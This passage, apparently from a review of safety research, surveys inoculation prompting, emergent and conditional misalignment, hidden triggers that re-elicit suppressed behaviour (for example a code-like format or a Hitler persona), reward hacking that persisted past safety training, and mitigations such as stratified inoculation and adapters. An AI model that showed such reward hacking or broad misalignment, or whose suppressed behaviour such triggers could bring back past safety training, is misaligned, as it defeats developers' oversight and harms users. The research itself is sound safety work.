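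*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in probabilities. Suppose training pushes the probability of an answer towards q, and the original model gives that answer probability p₀ with an ordinary prompt and p_s with the instruction. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the answer, the instruction reduces the pressure to learn it from β log(q/p₀) to β log(q/p_s), where β is a positive constant. If q is 0.4, p₀ is 0.01 and p_s is 0.2, training has to make the answer 40 times as likely without the instruction but only twice as likely with it.

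An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this account. They first taught a Qwen model to speak German when its system prompt named it Alice and Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, a model fine-tuned the same way spoke German as Bob. So the prompt kept German from spreading to Bob because the model had already learned that Alice speaks German. In a similar test with capital letters, however, the Alice prompt was much less effective.

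A stranger result came from fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on number lists written by a model that had been told to love owls. This raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Adding a prompt about loving owls prevented the increase, but so did a prompt about *hating* owls, which shouldn't make an owl lover's answers more likely. A prompt about loving birds did not prevent it. The researchers suspect that the lists made the word "owl" itself more prominent, in which case the prompt's use of the word mattered more than its meaning.

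### What happens during training

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by measuring what training does to a model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers that recommend manipulation and cruelty, then had another model score its new answers for evil from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 with no added prompt and 31.6 when each training example had one of three prompts asking for such behaviour. With neutral prompts, the score was still about 95% of what it was with no added prompt.

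The measurements fit the idea that the instruction makes the harmful answers less surprising. Before training, the model's average loss on these answers was 3.70. The evil prompts lowered it to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.83.

The researchers also compared the gradient, the direction in which training would change the model, with the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to evil. Without a prompt, training pushed the activations towards evil. This push was about as strong with neutral prompts, but close to zero with the evil prompts.

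The near-zero push toward evil under inoculation can't explain why the method works. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient that lay along the evil direction, the unprotected model still became evil, scoring 89.6 compared with 90.0 without the deletion. Deleting it from an inoculated model's training didn't weaken the protection either. The direction still matters in some way, because forcing training to push *against* evil lowered the unprotected model's score to 0.5.

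Protection doesn't require a lower loss. Grant and colleagues also tried preventative steering, which adds the evil direction to the model's activations during training but not afterwards. This protected the model even at strengths that raised the loss. The method also removed much of the evil behaviour from models that already had it, while inoculation prompting removed little.

The study found that models kept the wanted trait less well. When the harmful answers were also in capitals, the share of capitals in the model's later answers fell from 99.4% without protection to 54.8% with the three prompts. A single fixed prompt almost eliminated the evil behaviour but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. The researchers trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which reduced the use of capitals further, whereas Tan and colleagues trained only on the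 answers.

Some of the protection may also come from tying the behaviour to the training context. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt for the test, most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) found that certain prompts could bring suppressed behaviour back.

### Which words carry the signal?

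If surprising text drives the change, some words in a harmful answer should matter more than others. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for them in 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice. For each token y_i in an answer, they calculated

s_i = log p_tuned(y_i | question, earlier tokens) − log p_original(y_i | question, earlier tokens).

A high score means fine-tuning made the token much more likely. In a Llama model, the top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. The highest-scoring tokens included few medical terms and many words that express too much certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe".

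The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on the same advice, but used loss masking so that the models weren't trained to predict the highest-scoring 40% of tokens. The misalignment rate on non-medical questions fell from 8.6% to 0.4% for a Llama model and from 4.5% to 0.1% for a Qwen model. Masking a random 40% of tokens had no clear effect.

This fits the explanation based on surprise, because the original model tended to assign low probability to high-scoring tokens (a correlation of 0.68). But that correlation also makes the comparison with random tokens less fair. Leaving out the highest-scoring tokens removed more of the total loss than leaving out random ones, so those models may simply have learned less from the bad advice. Masud and Parvez trained each version only once and didn't test inoculation prompts.

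The role of confident language is less certain. Once the researchers controlled for word rarity, overconfident words still stood out in Llama but largely stopped doing so in Qwen. A model could plausibly learn more from the careless tone of bad advice than from its medical content, but the evidence comes from one model family.

### A false fact in a world where it is true

In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues found that context can also matter when the training text contains nothing harmful. They first fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more clearly wrong the answers were to the original model, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. With the mathematics data, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% for slightly wrong solutions to over 60% for absurd ones.

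They then chose 12 recent facts that the model already knew and wrote two kinds of training data for a false version of each. For the "instructed" data, they told a model to answer as if the false version were true and never admit it was false. For the "immersive" data, they described a world in which the false version was true, including its consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

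Both kinds of data taught the model to state the false fact, but the immersive data caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. To find out why, the researchers trained a probe to measure how strongly the model's activations still favoured the true statements. If t is the probe's average score for true statements, f its average for false ones and σ the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated text, the surviving belief in the truth is

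(t − f) / σ.

With the instructed data, this measure correlated with the misalignment rate at 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. After training on the immersive data, it was below zero for most facts, meaning the probe now favoured the false version. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to state things it still represents as false, and that a coherent alternative world reduces this conflict between what the model says and what it represents as true.

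The comparison is less strict than the teaching control, because the answers differ in wording as well as in the world they imply. A correlation over 12 facts also can't show that the surviving belief causes the misalignment. One fact, about Pluto, caused far more misalignment than the probe predicted. The researchers tested only Qwen and Gemma models and didn't try an inoculation prompt.

Filters for harmful content wouldn't help a developer choose between the two versions. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, though it and a GPT-4o judge flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

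The immersive version also has a serious drawback, since the model comes to treat a falsehood as true. A romance that consistently presents coercion as love is similarly immersive. If the result extends to moral claims, training on such a story might cause little general misalignment while making the model more likely to accept coercion. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a test of emergent misalignment that uses unrelated questions could easily miss the model's greater acceptance of coercion.

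## Does context remove the learned behaviour or make it conditional?

Context often makes the behaviour at least partly conditional. Inoculation prompting can nearly eliminate emergent misalignment on ordinary test questions, but prompts that resemble the training examples can bring some of it back. Two newer methods reduce this problem without solving it, and both can weaken the behaviour developers wanted to teach.

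### Why an ordinary test can't tell

A model that passes an ordinary test after such training may never have learned the general trait, or it may have learned the trait but show it only when a prompt resembles the training context. The test questions usually look nothing like the training data, so both kinds of model give the same good answers.

Suppose one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time in every context, while another gives them 60% of the time in the training context and 1% elsewhere. Both would score 1% on an ordinary test.

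Now suppose that a prompt only partly resembles the training context, and that the second model treats it as that context with weight w. Its rate of harmful answers is then

0.60w + 0.01(1 − w).

If w is 0.1, the rate is 6.9%, while the first model stays at 1%. If w is 0.01, the rate is about 1.6%. A test with 800 answers would then produce about 13 harmful answers instead of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tester therefore needs prompts with a fairly high weight, and has to know something about the training data to write them.

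### Harmless data and later training

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary tests with tests that contained such cues. The ordinary test consisted of eight open questions from earlier research on emergent misalignment, such as how to make money quickly. For models trained on insecure code, the test with a cue used the same questions but usually added a system prompt instruction to answer in a code-like format.

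The first experiments mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. In one dataset, every recipe with fish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. The cued questions for this dataset mentioned the sea or fishing. Other experiments mixed insecure code with ordinary chats, fine-tuned the model on good chats afterwards, or used training examples in which the user requested insecure code for teaching. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

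| Training data | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0 | 1.4 to 8.7 on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |
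| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 |

Mixing in chats almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the cue, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was nearly as high at 20% insecure code as at 90%. So the chats had mostly taught the model when to behave well. The cue brought out misaligned answers that went well beyond bad code and were as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

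Fine-tuning on good chats afterwards worked far better. The behaviour then appeared in 0.41% of answers, or about 10 of the 2,400 from three training runs. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, so some conditional behaviour survived, but this result alone would be a weak reason for alarm.

The problem was worse in a more realistic case that Dubiński and colleagues cite, from work by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic. The models had learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents with tools.

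Betley and colleagues found that teaching requests prevent broad misalignment. This finding still holds for GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time when the test prompt also mentioned a class. But GPT-4.1 gave them 7.1% of the time, even though the test prompt said the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same prompt, so the prompt alone didn't cause the misalignment.

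### Inoculation creates its own triggers

Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious. Unsurprisingly, the models misbehaved when given this prompt again. But they also misbehaved when given some harmless prompts, including ones that only asked them to be truthful or direct. Across the prompts tried, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%. The harmless prompts didn't have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

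Another dataset contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the same unusual format as the 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters. When tested without a system prompt, seven of them gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers, and only one clearly failed to improve.

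When the inoculation prompt was used again, the rate rose to nearly 100%, compared with 31% without inoculation. Even an instruction *never* to play unexpected characters brought the persona back in many answers. One loosely similar prompt had no effect on some models but produced the persona in 90% of answers from others. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test prompt closely resembled the training prompt. The wording of the inoculation prompt therefore affects how broad a range of prompts triggers the persona, but developers can't yet predict this well.

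The effect also depends on which model wrote the training answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt asking for such answers. When they tested it with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if another model had written the training answers, and to 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. This fits Wichers and colleagues' explanation of inoculation, because training has less to change when the answers are the model's own.

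Including the reasoning behind the wrong answers also lowered the rate. For a DeepSeek model, the rate with the training prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. With the reasoning removed from the same answers, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the fall.

These results may partly explain why inoculation works well at Anthropic. MacDiarmid and others reported that it reduced emergent misalignment there by 75–90% during reinforcement learning, in which models train on their own answers and reasoning. Their evaluations didn't include the inoculation prompt, so the reduction doesn't show whether the prompt could bring the behaviour back.

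### A test for conditional behaviour

To detect conditional behaviour, testers have to separate the effect of training from the ordinary effect of a prompt. Asking any model for poetry makes its answers more poetic, for example. *Inoculation Adapters* proposes subtracting this ordinary effect. If u is how strongly a model shows the unwanted trait, the strength of a trigger is

[u(trained, cue) − u(trained, neutral)] − [u(original, cue) − u(original, neutral)].

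The first bracket measures how much the cue changes the trained model's answers, and the second measures how much it changes the answers of the model before fine-tuning. For GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, the second bracket is zero because the original model gave no misaligned answers with or without the code-like prompt, so the strength of that prompt is about 22 percentage points. Testers can add a control model trained on harmless answers in the same format, as Dubiński and colleagues did with secure code, to show whether the harmful content caused the trigger or any fine-tuning on code would have.

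A large value shows that the behaviour is conditional on the cue. A value near zero rules out only that cue, so no finite list of prompts can prove that the behaviour is gone. Testers can broaden their search with prompts that negate the training instruction, copy its sentence structure or reuse its words in a harmless sense.

### Stratified inoculation

Ordinary inoculation puts the same request in front of every training example, so the model never sees the wanted behaviour without that request. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) changes this for datasets where most examples teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. Its method, stratified inoculation, requires a small set of clean examples that show only the wanted trait.

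Each experiment used about 5,000 training examples, 250 of them clean. The clean examples were repeated until they made up a quarter of the training run. The mixed examples kept the inoculation prompt, while the clean ones had varied prompts, such as an instruction to be helpful, an unrelated fact, a request for the opposite behaviour or an order to ignore the inoculation prompt. The model could therefore learn to show the unwanted trait only when given the inoculation prompt, and the wanted trait whatever the prompt.

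The table gives average trait scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores for the unwanted trait are averaged over six kinds of test prompt that don't ask for it. "All clean" is a model trained on about 5,000 different clean examples, which a developer in this situation wouldn't have.

| Wanted / unwanted trait | Unwanted, ordinary inoculation | Unwanted, stratified | Unwanted, all clean | Wanted, ordinary inoculation | Wanted, stratified | Wanted, all clean |
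|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 99.8 |
| French / capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 | 67.1 |
| Stating its confidence / poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
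| "If this, then that" guidance / dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 87.1 |

Stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait in all six cases and usually preserved more of the wanted trait. The exception was financial advice, where the score for technical terms fell by 7.8 points. Some of this loss may come from the clean answers, because the model trained only on clean answers also used fewer technical terms than the model trained with ordinary inoculation.

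Misalignment on unrelated questions also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% after training on the financial data, from 11.0% to 2.1% after the sports data and from 29.3% to 10.6% after the medical data. These rates count only coherent answers. The financial model's improvement came with some loss of coherence, since only 36% of its answers were coherent, compared with 50% after ordinary inoculation.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also compared the general abilities of the stratified models with those of models fine-tuned on the same data without inoculation. The stratified models did better on average in mathematics and general knowledge. On an instruction-following test, the average hardly changed, but accuracy dropped by about 5 to 8 percentage points in three of the six cases.

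Filtering remains a serious alternative to stratified inoculation. The researchers discarded all the mixed examples and trained on the 250 clean ones about 20 times each. On a scale where the original model scores 0 and the all-clean model 100, filtering scored 91 for the wanted trait, compared with 97 for stratified inoculation. Filtering also let through less of the unwanted trait than inoculation did. But in the financial case, it left 287 of the model's 600 answers too garbled to score. Keeping the mixed examples therefore helped mainly by preserving more of the wanted trait and keeping the answers readable.

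Labelling examples that contain the unwanted trait as clean can undo much of the benefit. When 5% of the examples labelled clean contained the trait, its average score rose from 22.4 to 29.7, and when half did, it rose to 58.9. Inoculating clean examples had little effect on the score, so inoculation is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

### Inoculation adapters

*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can attach to a model and later detach. The method has three steps:

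1. Developers train one adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait. These can come from an unrelated source.
2. They attach this adapter, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the mixed data.
3. They discard the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

In one experiment, researchers wanted a Qwen model to learn French from dangerous sports advice written in French. They first trained an adapter on 5,000 general chats that another model had rewritten to be extremely misaligned, then kept it attached while they trained a second adapter on the French advice. With the first adapter attached, the model could already produce much of the dangerous content, so training put less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. A random adapter of the same size gave almost no protection against learning the dangerous content.

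Inoculation adapters can work even when no prompt brings out the unwanted trait. In another experiment, the training answers were all in French, encoded with a cipher that changed the letters. The unwanted ability was writing in the cipher, which the original model couldn't do even with instructions. After training with an inoculation adapter, the model could write French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had seen no unencoded French during this training. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher.

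Across nine experiments, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting did. Two other versions added trainable gates, which control how strongly the adapters act on each token. One kept more of the wanted traits than the basic version and still suppressed the unwanted traits well. The other kept about as much of the wanted traits as ordinary fine-tuning but suppressed the unwanted traits less. The averages have wide confidence intervals, so the size of any advantage over older methods is uncertain.

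The researchers argue that the basic method is more likely to remove a trait than make it conditional, because a user can type an inoculation prompt, or something like it, but can't supply an adapter that the developers have discarded. In three experiments where inoculation prompting created triggers, they found no new triggers with the basic adapter. The first gated version had weak triggers in one experiment. The second had clear triggers in two, though these were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

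They also had an automated auditor hold 20 long conversations with each of several models and collect the most harmful prompts it found. On these prompts, models trained with the basic or first gated version were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that there are no hidden triggers.

One control suggests that the model can still learn to depend on the adapter. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait after it was detached. This dependence may be harmless for an unwanted trait if nobody can restore the adapter, but it could explain some of the loss of wanted behaviour.

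### When is conditional behaviour acceptable?

A novelist may want a model that can write a convincing coercive husband. The model should produce his threats and excuses when the story calls for them, so the behaviour has to be conditional. The same behaviour is a fault if it appears in ordinary conversation, for example if a woman describes her partner's jealousy and the model defends him as if he were the hero of a romance.

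A novelist and a woman seeking advice about her relationship may both write about jealousy, a phone and a frightened woman. If the model reacts to these words instead of the request for fiction, it could give the woman seeking advice the coercive character's view of her situation. The Hitler experiment supports this concern, because shared words could trigger the persona despite an instruction in the prompt not to use it. The triggered behaviour was also broad, so a model that writes a coercive character in a scene, which is acceptable, might also give the novelist coercive advice about her own marriage, which is not.

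A model can also fail the novelist by responding only to particular wording. After stratified inoculation, Dymkiewicz and colleagues' French-speaking model scored 90.6 for capital letters with the exact inoculation prompt, but 14.0 with other requests for capitals. Such a narrow trigger makes accidents less likely, but it doesn't mean the model understands when someone wants the behaviour.

To give only some users access to a behaviour, the researchers added a password to the inoculation prompt and trained the model to behave well without it. The model showed much less of the unwanted trait when the password was wrong or missing than when it was correct. As with a special tag, a provider that runs the model on its own servers could remove the password from unauthorised requests.

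If nobody needs the behaviour, developers can weaken the trigger by adding the inoculation prompt to some clean examples too. Replacing half the mixed answers under that prompt with clean ones roughly halved the unwanted trait when testers asked for it in the same words, but a substantial amount remained.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining tags

Tags in pretraining are designed to make behaviour conditional, but the tag may not be the only condition the model learns. Abusive posts have a typical layout, vocabulary and subject, which predict abuse whether or not the developer adds a tag. A prompt with these features but no tag might therefore bring out some of the abuse, much as a code-like format brought out misalignment in GPT-4o.

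O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine token is the closest evidence that tagging makes the behaviour conditional, because ordinary phrases with a similar meaning brought the harmful behaviour back. But their model was trained on the harmful examples during fine-tuning, as were the models in the inoculation experiments. Those examples were the assistant's own replies, usually only a few thousand of them. In pretraining, most harmful text comes from other speakers, and the tag appears with far more varied documents. That variety could make the tag a more precise signal, but we can't tell from fine-tuning experiments whether it does.

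Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was harmless. They suggest that a few bad examples in a realistic training mixture could have a similar effect. However, later training on good examples removed nearly all the conditional misalignment in their experiments. Pretraining is followed by a lot of other training, so a base model might have a strong hidden trigger that post-training makes much weaker.

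The effect of labelling mistakes may carry over more directly. If untagged text teaches a model how to behave by default, harmful documents that the classifier misses will do more damage than harmless ones it tags by mistake. A developer might then set a lower threshold for tagging than for deletion, but not too low, because the model also needs untagged examples of people discussing violence or coercion responsibly.
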